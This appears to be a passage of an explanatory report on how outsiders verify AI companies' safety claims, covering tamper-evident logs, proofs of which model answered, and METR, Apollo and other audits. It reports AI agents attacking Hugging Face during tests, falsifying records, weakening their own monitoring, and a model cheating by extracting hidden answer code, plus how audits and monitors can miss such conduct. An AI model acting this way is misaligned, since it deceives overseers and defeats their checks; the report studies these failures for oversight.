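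The company can add a digital signature to each hash using a secret key, and anyone can check it with the matching public key, so the company cannot later deny having issued the hash. The signature does not prevent the company from keeping two logs and showing a different one to each auditor. To reveal this, the people who receive the hashes have to compare them, or the company has to publish them publicly. An outside party should also record when each hash arrived, since the company could backdate its own entries.

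Outsiders can already do some of this for public documents without a company's help. ConductAtlas (2026), an archive of companies' policy pages, stores what appear to be SHA-256 hashes of successive versions of OpenAI's safety page. On 5 September it recorded that links to several system cards (OpenAI's safety reports on its models) had disappeared and that a "Load more" button had appeared. It rated the change as low severity. The archive can't show why the page changed, and the documents may have moved behind the button.

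None of these tools can show that a record was complete or true when someone wrote it. If staff never enter an incident, or describe a break-in as a minor configuration error, every hash in the log will still be correct. Tamper-evident logs make it harder to alter past entries after an investigation begins, but an auditor still has to look for missing entries in the ways described above.

### Proving which model produced an answer

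A company can pass a safety evaluation with one model and serve customers another, and neither the evaluator nor the customers can tell from the answers. On 2 November 2026 Anthropic published FlashProve, a research prototype intended to make such a switch detectable. According to Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026), the provider first publishes a commitment to the model's weights, then supplies a proof with each answer that those weights produced it. Anyone with the commitment, the question and the answer can check the proof without seeing the weights.

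The proofs take a lot of computation. Anthropic tested FlashProve on Llama 4 Maverick, a Meta model with 400 billion parameters, and measured an overhead of about 72 times the graphics-processor time of ordinary use, rising to 94 times at the heaviest load, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026). One H100 processor proves about 110 tokens, or word fragments, per second. That is still much faster than an earlier system, VerInf, which needed 14.3 hours for 1,000 tokens on the same model, according to an Anthropic report cited by Infobae.

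Another prototype covers more of each answer but does not hide the weights. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026), a preprint from the company MoonMath.ai, reports tests on models of about 30 billion parameters.

| | FlashProve | Sable |
|---|---|---|
| Longest text tested | 1,024 tokens | 16,384 tokens |
| Proving time against ordinary running | 72 to 94 times | 41 to 50 times |
| Size of a proof | About 19 MB | 106 to 477 MiB |
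| Time to check a proof on a CPU | 17 seconds on 24 threads, 21 on one | 19 to 56 seconds on one core |
| Hides the weights | Yes | No |
| Covers random sampling of words | No | Yes |

The overheads are not directly comparable because Anthropic compared FlashProve with a standard serving program, while Solberg compared Sable with his own engine running the same integer version of the model. Solberg puts Sable's cost at 6.4 cents for a 4,096-token request. He calculates that about 20,000 Sable proofs would reveal a secret model's weights, so Sable suits audits of models whose weights are already public.

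By default, a FlashProve proof checks only one token of a reply. An optional setting checks every token, but against a looser standard. Solberg also points out that a reply someone has cut short would still pass the check as a shorter reply.

Both systems also generate proofs for an integer version of the model, because ordinary floating-point arithmetic can give slightly different results depending on how the server groups its work. Ticong reports in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You* that none of 192 stored replies from ordinary inference matched the integer model's first choice of token at every position. Sable's integer model agreed with the original's first choice at 86.3% of positions. An evaluator who tested the ordinary version would therefore have to test the integer version too.

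*FlashProve-Next* (2026) proposes getting round this with proofs that tolerate rounding in the provider's normal software and cover only a random sample of requests. It has been demonstrated on models of up to 30 billion parameters. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026) also uses random spot checks, which cut proving time from minutes to milliseconds but give a weaker guarantee. *TOPLOC* stores a 258-byte fingerprint of the model's internal calculations for every 32 tokens. It detected every change of model, prompt or numerical precision in its own tests, but the checker needs a copy of the model. Some processors can also certify what software they are running, as the page for FAR.AI's *AViD Workshop 2026* explains, but the checker has to trust the hardware.

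Checking a random sample of answers could make even proofs that need a lot of computation practical. If a provider secretly used a different model for 1% of requests, 300 randomly chosen checks would catch it with a probability of 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%. At 72 times the processor time of an ordinary request, those checks would use as much as 21,600 ordinary requests, adding roughly 2% for a service handling a million. The provider must commit to its answers before it learns which ones the checker will pick. Sampling works much less well for rare events. If only one answer in the million came from the wrong model, the same 300 checks would have a 0.03% chance of finding it.

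Ticong reports that Anthropic describes FlashProve's code as an unmaintained research artefact and has announced no plan to use it in Claude. If a developer adopted such a system, an evaluator could confirm that the public was using the model it had tested. That would not have exposed the incidents of 2026, because the agents that attacked Hugging Face were running in OpenAI's own tests, and proofs attached to customers' answers would not have covered them.

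## How a third-party audit tests a safety claim

In a third-party audit, an outside body examines whether a company's safety claims are true and its controls work. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) add in *Frontier AI Auditing* that auditors need deep access to non-public information. Without it, they can test a released chatbot but can't compare the company's account with its records.

Most of the published experience with third-party audits comes from METR, one of the two groups that investigated the Hugging Face attack. Since 2025 it has reviewed Anthropic's written risk assessments, tested models before release, assessed four companies at once and examined the logs of a serious incident. In each case the company had some control over what METR could see or publish.

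### Choosing the claim

An auditor needs a claim specific enough to be proved wrong. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) made such a claim when it concluded that the company's deployed models posed a "very low, but not fully negligible" risk of sabotage. It defined sabotage as harmful actions that a model takes by itself, against its developer's intentions, and that contribute to a later catastrophe. The report considered nine routes to such harm, including a model poisoning the training data of its successors. It relied on three general claims about Claude Opus 4: the model was unreliable at very complex tasks, it could not reliably hide its reasoning while doing complex tasks, and it was unlikely to have stable dangerous goals.

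METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) assessed whether each claim was supported by enough information and sound reasoning, and whether METR agreed with it. METR agreed that the risk was low, but objected that Anthropic had not specified how difficult a task must be to count as "complex". This matters because a model might hide a simple bad motive without having to reason about it in writing.

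A company can make an audit easy to pass by offering a claim that is true but narrower than the danger people worry about. Anthropic's risk report of February 2026 argued that the risk from automated research and development was low because Claude Opus 4.6 could not fully automate that work. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* points out that AI could speed up AI research dramatically while people still set its direction. An auditor who confirmed only that the model could not replace researchers would not have examined that possibility.

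### Agreeing scope and access

An audit's scope determines which models, dates, teams and risks the auditor may examine. METR reviewed only one section of the February risk report and did not look at the two sections on chemical and biological weapons. In August, Anthropic disclosed that filters meant to stop its models from helping to build biological weapons had been off for contractors' chats from May 2025 to April 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Nothing suggests that Anthropic steered METR away from the problem, but anyone who took METR's review as a check on the whole report would have wrongly assumed that it covered biological weapons, one of the report's most serious subjects.

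OpenAI set the scope of the Hugging Face investigation. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) gives the agreed period as 26 June to 13 July, slightly longer than Fortune reported. The period includes the 27 June alert, but almost every transcript the investigators read dated from 7 July or later. OpenAI excluded its own investigation, its planned repairs and the earlier incidents in training.

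Brundage and colleagues recommend auditing a company as a whole, including how it uses models internally and makes safety decisions. They use the term "abstraction error" for drawing conclusions about an organisation from tests of one model.

How much an auditor can learn within the agreed scope depends on their access to the model. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper et al., 2024) argues that auditors who can only send a model inputs and read its outputs cannot examine it rigorously. They can try only a tiny fraction of possible inputs, so they may miss a failure that a rare prompt would trigger. With the model's weights, they could search for such prompts more efficiently, study the model's internal calculations, or retrain it to test for hidden abilities.

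| Access | What the auditor can examine | What can still escape notice |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs and outputs ("black box") | Replies to chosen prompts | Failures that no prompt triggered; good behaviour put on for a test |
| Written reasoning, and versions with fewer safeguards | The model's "chain of thought", the text in which it works through a task; abilities that filters normally block | Reasoning that the model never writes down |
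| Weights ("white box") | Internal calculations; behaviour after retraining | How the company trains, monitors and uses the model |
| Records and staff ("outside the box") | Training methods, internal tests, incident logs, decisions | Whatever staff never recorded or mentioned |

An auditor investigating concealment especially needs access to the company's records and staff, because even complete access to a model's weights would not show when the company learned of an incident.

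Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels to indicate how much confidence an audit deserves:

- AAL-1 matches the best current practice. Auditors rely heavily on information from the company and mainly assess a particular system. The paper recommends this level as a starting point for frontier AI in general.
- AAL-2 requires more non-public information, less reliance on the company's statements and a broader view of its risks. It is the paper's near-term goal for the leading developers.
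- AAL-3 would take still fewer assumptions for granted, but is not yet technically or organisationally feasible.
- AAL-4 would allow auditors to rule out significant deception by the company. It is not yet feasible either.

By this scale, no audit available today can rule out that a company has seriously deceived its auditor. Brundage's institute, AVERI, promotes auditing, so it had no obvious reason to understate what audits can do.

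### Gathering documents and interviewing staff

METR's first review of Anthropic began on 20 August 2025, when Anthropic shared a draft of its sabotage report and marked the passages it planned to redact. It also handed over an internal critique of the report and samples of test data.

METR then sent Anthropic an "assurance checklist" of assumptions that METR's judgement would depend on. It asked Anthropic to confirm, for example, that it had not trained the model in a way that would quietly reduce a dangerous ability, had not penalised the model for writing down bad intentions, and had never seen the model underperform on purpose. METR also asked Anthropic to let its own employees read the answers, since they might notice a false one. Such answers are attestations, which are formal statements by the company that something is true. But METR could not publish them, so outsiders cannot hold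 Anthropic to what it said.

Anthropic initially indicated that its training put negligible pressure on the model's chain of thought. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated further, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. The correction mattered because a model penalised for writing down a plan to cheat may learn to cheat without writing it down. METR's question led to the correction, but Anthropic's staff had to find the evidence, so a company that preferred its first answer could have repeated it.

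METR asked to interview employees who had not seen the answers, to check whether the answers matched what staff believed. Anthropic invited volunteers on its internal chat system and allowed METR to contact them and other employees privately. By the time it published, METR had interviewed one person and found no substantial inconsistency. One interview can expose a falsehood that everyone in the company knows about, but probably not one known only to a small team. A company with something to hide could also influence who volunteers, or keep the people who know most from being interviewed.

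METR acknowledged that it had to assume Anthropic was answering in good faith on many points, and that its methods would not hold up if a developer tried to game the review. For instance, it couldn't directly verify Anthropic's estimates of how much more effective computing power had gone into Opus 4 than into earlier models. The review is therefore a limited model for auditing a company that outsiders no longer trust to answer in good faith.

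Documents can also mislead if the company chooses which ones to hand over. In the Hugging Face investigation, two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research planned to spend two days at OpenAI at the end of July. In their first report, they raised questions about how OpenAI had put together the data, and OpenAI invited them back for two more days. After they noted in their second report that the data was incomplete, OpenAI invited them again and provided a wider set. They eventually received about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files. OpenAI could have declined at either point, which would have left the investigators to publish conclusions based on a narrower sample.

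The investigators found that about 1,200 agents had used an unauthorised message board and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. Contrary to the first accounts, the agents seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked, not to steal the answers. In roughly 7% of the transcripts they evaluated, the investigators also found that agents had falsified parts of the record by substituting one command for another. The falsifications they saw were small, but they complicate any audit that relies on logs, because even an honest company can give an auditor a false record if its agents have altered it.

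### Testing the model

When auditors run a model through a set of tasks, the result depends heavily on the test conditions. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) advises evaluators to report both the budget and the "harness", meaning the prompts, tools and memory that surround a model while it works. It cites a cybersecurity test by the UK's AI Security Institute in which performance rose by up to 59% when the institute increased the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens, and was still improving at the highest budget. A developer that wanted a model to look harmless could therefore give evaluators little time, poor tools or a small computing allowance.

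METR's evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 shows how much can depend on a scoring decision. METR estimates a model's 50% time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled person, that the model completes half the time. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same harness. In one task it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR calculated the horizon in three ways:

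| How METR treated the cheating attempts | Estimated horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures, its usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out altogether | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | More than 270 hours | Not reported |

METR considered none of these figures a robust measurement. It still concluded that the model could not fully automate AI research, relying partly on the long-term trend and partly on OpenAI's own results from other tests, which the company had given it.

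A test can also give misleading results if the model recognises it. OpenAI's playbook describes an evaluation in which Apollo Research, another outside tester, gave GPT-5.5 a reason to underperform by suggesting that high scores might block its release. The model still answered correctly, but in 52% of these samples its reasoning showed at least moderate signs that it suspected its alignment was being tested. None of the comparison samples showed signs that strong. Without access to the reasoning, Apollo would have seen only the scores, which were reassuring.

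On 26 June, METR wrote that it was somewhat reassured that OpenAI had caught GPT-5.6 Sol cheating and concealing misbehaviour, and had reported it. METR reasoned that a company able to detect these tendencies would probably also detect worse ones. Within three weeks, agents running GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased model had broken into Hugging Face, and OpenAI did not recognise its own role until 20 July. METR had inferred the quality of OpenAI's monitoring largely from incidents OpenAI had chosen to share, which could not show what the monitoring missed. In the same post, METR warned that if future models misbehaved less visibly, outsiders would need deep access to internal systems to tell whether the models were behaving better or hiding their misbehaviour.

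### Weighing the evidence

An auditor may agree with a company's conclusion and still find that the company has not supported it. This happened with Anthropic's February 2026 report on automated research. Opus 4.6 had reached the top of most of the company's automated tests, so Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees about whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the tools around it.

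The lowest probability employees could choose in the survey was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". Someone who put the chance at 1% and someone who put it at 49% would both have ticked that box. METR also objected to the small sample and to the framing, because a heading referred to abilities "that we don't expect to see". The survey could show that employees were concerned, but it could not have shown that the risk was very low, even if every employee had ticked the most reassuring box.

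Five employees initially gave a different answer. Anthropic contacted them and later reported that no participant believed the model met the threshold. METR learned from its correspondence with Anthropic that one of the five had never directly answered the question. METR said an accurate summary would have been that 15 participants put the chance below 50% and one gave no direct answer. The error was small, but outsiders could not have found it without access to that correspondence. METR saw no reason to think Anthropic had pressed the five hard, though it had read only summaries of the conversations.

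METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk was very low, but it relied on other evidence. Its own tests had found limits to Opus 4.6's abilities, and nobody had credibly reported that the model had automated a dangerous field of research during months of public use. If METR had relied only on Anthropic's original evidence, it would probably have disagreed. A company could truthfully announce that an independent reviewer had agreed with its conclusion without mentioning that the reviewer had found its evidence inadequate.

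### Drafting and company review

Auditors usually show a company their draft so that it can correct mistakes and protect secrets, which can improve both the audit and the company's own report. An earlier draft of METR's 2025 review raised 17 minor and six significant issues with Anthropic's report. After both METR and Anthropic made revisions, the published review raised nine minor and three significant ones. But a reader who sees only the final version cannot tell whether the company fixed a problem or just removed the wording that made it visible.

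METR later dealt with this by publishing two versions of its reviews. In March, it published one version of its review of Anthropic's sabotage report on Opus 4.6 for the 11 February text and another for the revised 3 March text (METR, 2026). It also published two versions of its review of automated research. The updated version of that review no longer listed the survey error, because METR expected Anthropic to correct it, but METR advised readers to use the original (METR, 2026). Publishing the original lets outsiders see both the mistake and the correction.

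Companies have had different powers over METR's texts:

| METR's work | What the company could do | What METR could not establish |
|---|---|---|
| Review of Anthropic's sabotage report, 2025 | Review the text before publication; it changed nothing | Whether all the checklist answers were true |
| Review of Anthropic's section on automated research, 2026 | Veto publication or redact text; it did neither | Exactly what passed between Anthropic and the five employees |
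| *Frontier Risk Report*, 2026 | Withdraw silently, or redact its own information; it could not veto the final report | Whether the companies had disclosed everything relevant |
| Evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, 2026 | Approve or block the post | The model's true time horizon |
| Hugging Face investigation, 2026 | Redact non-public information | Whether OpenAI's own report on the incident was accurate |

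The informal terms of review were sometimes narrower than the legal ones. OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve METR's post on GPT-5.6 Sol. METR understood that the teams would check only for confidential material, and it did not change its conclusions or tone. But it told readers that OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions that depended on non-public information, and warned them not to treat the evaluation as robust oversight.

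OpenAI had somewhat more influence on the text about Hugging Face. Its feedback went beyond redactions, and METR changed the text's emphasis and tone as well as making corrections. METR stood by its substantive findings, but admitted that worry about discouraging companies from inviting outside investigators had affected its judgement. OpenAI also limited the report to thirty verbatim extracts from the agents' reasoning, although METR's private version contained more than a hundred. METR did not see OpenAI's technical report before publication and had no mandate to check it.

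Redaction does less damage when readers can see where it happened. In its 2025 review, METR confirmed that Anthropic had marked every redaction in the public version. METR judged the redactions reasonable and stated which ones affected its conclusions. Its later reports include a redaction summary statement on whether the company removed anything important without an explanation in the text. Outsiders must still rely on METR's judgement about the missing material because they can't examine it themselves.

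### OpenAI's case for prior approval

OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) defends the company's right to approve testers' publications. It argues that outsiders need access to confidential material, such as unreleased versions or models without safeguards, to test a model properly, and that a careless report could disclose trade secrets or get facts wrong. OpenAI therefore asks testers to sign non-disclosure agreements and reviews their publications for confidentiality and accuracy. The company says several testers have published their work after such a review, including METR with its report on GPT-5, and that payment never depends on the result.

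OpenAI also argues that testers do not always need to repeat its experiments. For the release of its open-weight model gpt-oss, it tested how dangerous the model could become if someone retrained it for harm. Few organisations outside the large developers had the equipment to run that experiment, so OpenAI asked outside experts to review its method. It changed the experiment in response and published its reasons for rejecting some of their recommendations, so outsiders can judge how it treated the advice.

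METR, too, considers it reasonable for developers to check reports for secrets, but two contract extracts that OpenAI published give it broader power. One requires testers to submit research for "review and approval in writing prior to any publication". The other treats the tester's own work and the terms of the agreement as confidential. Neither limits OpenAI's grounds for refusal to confidentiality and accuracy, so outsiders can rely only on its stated policy. OpenAI could meet its own aims with a contract that let it remove listed kinds of secrets but not conclusions about risk.

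### Publication and silent withdrawal

In its May 2026 *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, METR made its own assessment of the risk from AI agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, rather than reviewing a case written by each company. The companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw reasoning, and answered questions about how they used and monitored AI.

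METR assessed whether the agents could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that they plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small ones, but lacked the means to make them highly robust against countermeasures. It also expected the danger to grow substantially within months. METR gave this warning before the Hugging Face attack, but had no power to make any company act on it.

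None of the four companies could veto the final report, which METR considered a real improvement on earlier arrangements. But until a company approved the release of its non-public information, it could leave without METR telling the public. Readers therefore cannot know whether another company joined and left after seeing unwelcome findings. METR also let companies redact or anonymise information about themselves, avoided inviting comparisons between them, and left out some unflattering claims that it considered neither solidly defensible nor especially relevant.

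Anthropic's terms for the review of automated research were stricter in that it could veto publication, but more open in that METR could say publicly that the review was under way, so outsiders could have noticed if no report appeared. If each company's assessment were announced this way at the start, no company could withdraw silently, though some might then refuse to take part.

### Following up

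An accurate audit can go out of date within days if the developer changes a model, its tools or its monitoring. Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors specify the conditions under which their findings hold and withdraw the findings when those conditions change. They also recommend new reviews after major releases and serious incidents, with automatic monitoring in between. Without such conditions, a company can keep citing a clean report long after replacing the system the auditor examined.

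METR has begun to repeat its assessments. It published reviews of two sections of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report on 20 October and 5 November, according to its list of publications. That report raised Anthropic's estimate of catastrophic risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* also lists a second risk assessment exercise, covering August to October.

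Follow-up should also establish whether the company fixed what the auditor found. In 2025 METR advised Anthropic to gather and document more incidents and share them with reviewers, because a statement that staff found nothing worrying is weak evidence if they did not look hard. After the Hugging Face attack, METR argued that investigators should trace misbehaviour to its causes in training and judge whether the planned repairs would address them. The Decoder reports that METR thought such an investigation, done in full, could take weeks or months. METR's investigation at OpenAI lasted six days on site and did not cover OpenAI's planned repairs.

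## Evaluators who work inside the company

An embedded evaluator is an outsider who works inside a company for weeks or months, with access to its internal systems and staff. The investigators who spent six days at OpenAI after the Hugging Face attack saw fuller data only after the company invited them back. An embedded evaluator could have looked for that data without waiting for an invitation.

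On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay urging AI companies to slow down and pledged that Anthropic would admit embedded evaluators. Sam Altman made the same pledge for OpenAI that day, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter, thezvi. Altman said OpenAI's evaluators would have "employee-like access" to its internal systems, according to *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, an NPR story published by Boise State Public Radio. In October, METR said that anyone experimenting on unreleased models would ideally have much the same access as an employee studying the same question, including to the company's code and infrastructure, its training code and its simulation tools.

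The table compares two arrangements that began before the pledges with two that companies announced afterwards.

| | METR and Redwood Research at OpenAI | METR's study of research speed at Anthropic | METR's risk assessment at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duration | 21 July to 11 August | 12 August to 29 October | Announced 15 October; no end date reported | Four months; announced 16 November |
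| People | One from each group | About 2.5 full-time staff | Six | Six |
| Systems | Internal code and documentation | Benchmark scores, training and computing data | Roughly what Anthropic's own risk teams use | Selected models, training data, test results and monitoring records |
| Staff contact | Some technical staff | About 15 interviews | Staff may share information as with colleagues, with exceptions | Pre-approved staff; others only after telling OpenAI |
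| Internal messages | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported | No access to Slack, the company's messaging tool |
| Right to publish | A broad summary only | Yes, after redaction | Yes; Anthropic has no veto | Two reports, after redaction |
| Company's redaction right | Sensitive information | Any non-public information | Narrow categories fixed in advance | Confidential information, including evidence |
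| Right to disclose redactions | No | Yes | Yes, and to dispute them | Yes, and to explain their effect |

### Three weeks at OpenAI

On 21 July, METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher to examine the system that OpenAI uses to monitor its agents. OpenAI told the public the same day that its agents had attacked Hugging Face. The researchers had access to internal code and documentation, and could talk to some technical staff. They were accompanied on site and worked on OpenAI devices that never left the building, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, a Reuters report.

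The researchers found several new flaws in the monitoring. OpenAI received a 61-page report on them, and a broad summary was published on 22 October, ten weeks after the visit ended. OpenAI had the right to redact sensitive information, and METR and Redwood could not independently disclose whether it had done so, so readers can't tell whether anything is missing from the summary. METR and Redwood said they expected more transparency in future evaluations.

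OpenAI told the evaluators it had fixed every flaw that affected its production safeguards, but they did not verify the fixes. They had assessed the monitoring system as it stood on or before 21 July, and OpenAI was already expanding it. By October, people still had to rely mostly on OpenAI to learn how well it monitored its agents.

The visit is better evidence that embedded evaluators find faults. In March, METR had reported that one of its staff spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and discovered several new vulnerabilities. Each visit lasted only three weeks, and the evaluators found faults that the company's own staff had apparently missed. But both companies wanted the evaluators to find faults in their software, so neither visit tested whether an evaluator could uncover something the company wanted to hide.

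### Anthropic's three tiers

Anthropic announced on 15 October that six METR employees now had hardware, office space and access to internal systems roughly equivalent to those of its own risk assessment teams, according to a Reuters report carried by CNA. Anthropic's staff may share information with the METR employees as they would with a colleague who works on alignment risk. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) lists three exceptions: customer data, material covered by lawyer-client privilege, and details of the models' architecture.

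The exception for legal advice could matter most after an accusation of concealment. Companies often investigate serious incidents through their lawyers, and the resulting documents may be the best record of what senior staff knew and when. Even an evaluator who can move freely around the office might never see those documents.

Anthropic cannot veto METR's assessments of its risks, incidents and practices. It can require redactions in "narrow and predefined" categories, and METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, provided it doesn't reveal the redacted text. These terms are a large improvement on those of METR's review of Anthropic's research section earlier in the year, when the company could have blocked publication altogether. METR said its report would describe the scope, access and other limits of its work, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator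 METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*.

METR is the only evaluator in the top tier of a three-tier system. Evaluators in the middle tier see less than METR but can also publish without approval and dispute redactions. Those in the bottom tier carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's permission to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit in the bottom tier, is reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of Anthropic's August risk report.

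In the same announcement, Anthropic set out four conditions for a good outside evaluator: expertise, financial and operational independence, sufficient access, and freedom to publish without prior restrictions. An evaluator in the bottom tier lacks the freedom to publish without such restrictions. Anthropic has a better reason for caution with SecureBio than with most reviewers, since a careless report on biological weapons could help someone build them. But a contract that let Anthropic remove dangerous technical details would deal with that risk and still let SecureBio say, without permission, that a safeguard had failed. Anthropic has said it will consider giving SecureBio more access and freedom after the review.

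Anthropic compared its system to bank supervision, in which regulators station examiners inside the largest banks. Jacob Krell, of the security firm Suzu Labs, replied that large banks get teams of examiners with decades of established procedure, and that six people "cannot audit a frontier AI lab". He expected them to spend most of their time keeping up with documents, according to Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. In the same article, John Strand, of Black Hills Information Security, welcomed the arrangement as the kind of oversight people had been asking for.

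The Hugging Face investigation supports Krell's worry about volume. Its three investigators had so much material that they handed much of the analysis to AI agents, which they considered far less reliable than human researchers. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), one of the investigators, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote that the agents' work often missed key details or was wrong or overconfident. Wider access would have made this problem worse unless more people had joined the investigation.

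### OpenAI's four agreements

On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with four assessors, which would get "some of the same internal resources our researchers use", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Besides METR and Apollo, it chose Transluce, a lab that evaluates AI models, and Goodfire, a company that studies the calculations inside them.

| Assessor | Task | Time | Publication |
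|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Four months | Two reports |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Not reported | Findings after redaction |
| Transluce | Quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks; both sides intend about eight more in early 2027 | Nothing about models used only inside OpenAI |
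| Goodfire | Monitoring and debugging models during training | Not reported | Lessons and findings as work proceeds |

Goodfire's work is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, and thezvi compares it to contract work. The work may make OpenAI's models safer without giving outsiders much reason to believe the company's claims about them.

METR's task is closer to an audit. In reinforcement learning, a developer trains a model by rewarding successful attempts at a task, and this can also teach it to cheat. METR may sample saved versions of the model, its attempts at tasks and the records of OpenAI's monitoring, and decide for itself what to look for, but only within a single training run. OpenAI acknowledges in a footnote to its announcement that METR had proposed a broader survey of misalignment. The two had tentatively agreed to a second, wider assessment of monitoring but had not settled its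 scope.

Apollo will examine four claims:

1. Training did not give models an incentive to subvert their developers' controls.
2. Strong tests and deliberate attacks do not lead models to do so.
3. Models have not tried to do so during internal use.
4. OpenAI would be able to detect the reasoning behind such an attempt.

These claims are specific enough to be proved wrong, unlike "highly isolated" in July. The third already looks doubtful, because agents had weakened their own monitoring in the incidents OpenAI disclosed in October. Apollo could still endorse that claim if it defined subversion narrowly, so readers will need to check the definition before they read the verdict.

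thezvi points out that none of the four assessments will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. METR had also asked to analyse internal incidents, using Hugging Face as its example. For a company accused of keeping quiet about the German wiki, this is a serious gap. None of the assessors has the job of finding out when OpenAI's staff learned of an incident and why they waited to disclose it.

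### Whom Apollo may talk to

Apollo's agreement also restricts what it can do with information from employees. OpenAI chooses the list of staff the assessors can speak to. If an employee not on the list approaches Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI told NPR that assessors can ask to talk to people not on the list.

Suppose a listed engineer tells Apollo that a monitoring tool was switched off for a week. Apollo cannot publish this on the engineer's word alone. It can look for independent evidence, such as gaps in the logs, and publish if it finds enough. Otherwise it must ask OpenAI to attest that the tool was off. If OpenAI does, Apollo can publish the fact. If OpenAI declines, Apollo can disclose that and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions.

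An attestation improves on the checklist that METR used at Anthropic in 2025, because METR could not publish Anthropic's answers. It puts the company on record, so outsiders can hold the company to its statement later. A published refusal is also a warning, though it may be a vague one if Apollo cannot describe what it asked OpenAI to confirm.

The procedure is weakest for an employee who wants to report something the company would prefer to keep quiet. Apollo's request for an attestation would reveal to OpenAI what Apollo had learned, and if only a few people knew about the monitoring tool, OpenAI could probably guess who had told Apollo. An employee who wasn't on the approved list would face this risk before the conversation had really begun. Even if OpenAI never misused this knowledge, employees might stay silent for fear that it would.

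Sydney Von Arx of Nightingale, one of the researchers who found the German wiki, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read Slack. Messages are useful because people write them before they know that an outsider will be interested. If staff had discussed the June alert on Slack, their messages could show what they thought it meant at the time, whereas an interview four months later would show what they remembered or were willing to say.

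### How fast was Anthropic's research moving?

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on 5 November 2026, examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research and development. This matters for safety because dangerous new abilities could appear suddenly if AI greatly accelerates the building of better AI. Outsiders can't measure the rate of progress well, since the companies keep their newest models to themselves.

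Over eleven weeks, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff examined training data, benchmark scores, staff numbers and computing use, and held about 15 interviews. METR took no payment, but Anthropic supplied free tokens, which METR used mostly for data analysis, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Anthropic's own models therefore presumably did some of the analysis. In a few cases Anthropic withheld information it considered too sensitive, and the interviews did not cover particularly sensitive topics.

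METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3 times. Part of the evidence was an index that combines many benchmark results into one score. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

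Other ways of analysing the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, its estimate was 1.4. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores might have been too low, or that its models might be less closely tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration, and guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of it. If the pace had doubled, Anthropic would be improving its models at about 1.2 times the old rate without AI's help.

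Anthropic's staff gave much higher estimates of their own productivity. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, users of the most capable internal model said in informal Slack polls that they were around 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence because staff had answered with little effort, and because a person who works faster doesn't speed up the whole company by the same amount.

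METR's benchmark estimate was higher than the 1.7 Anthropic had given in the system card for its Haiku 5.5 model because METR's access let it include newer, unreleased models, as Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains. Since 1.7 lies well inside METR's confidence interval, the higher figure doesn't show that the system card was wrong. But thezvi argues in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone looking only at public models could have seen steady progress apart from a single jump with the Mythos model. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop their own successors.) The unreleased models make that reading hard to defend.

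### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

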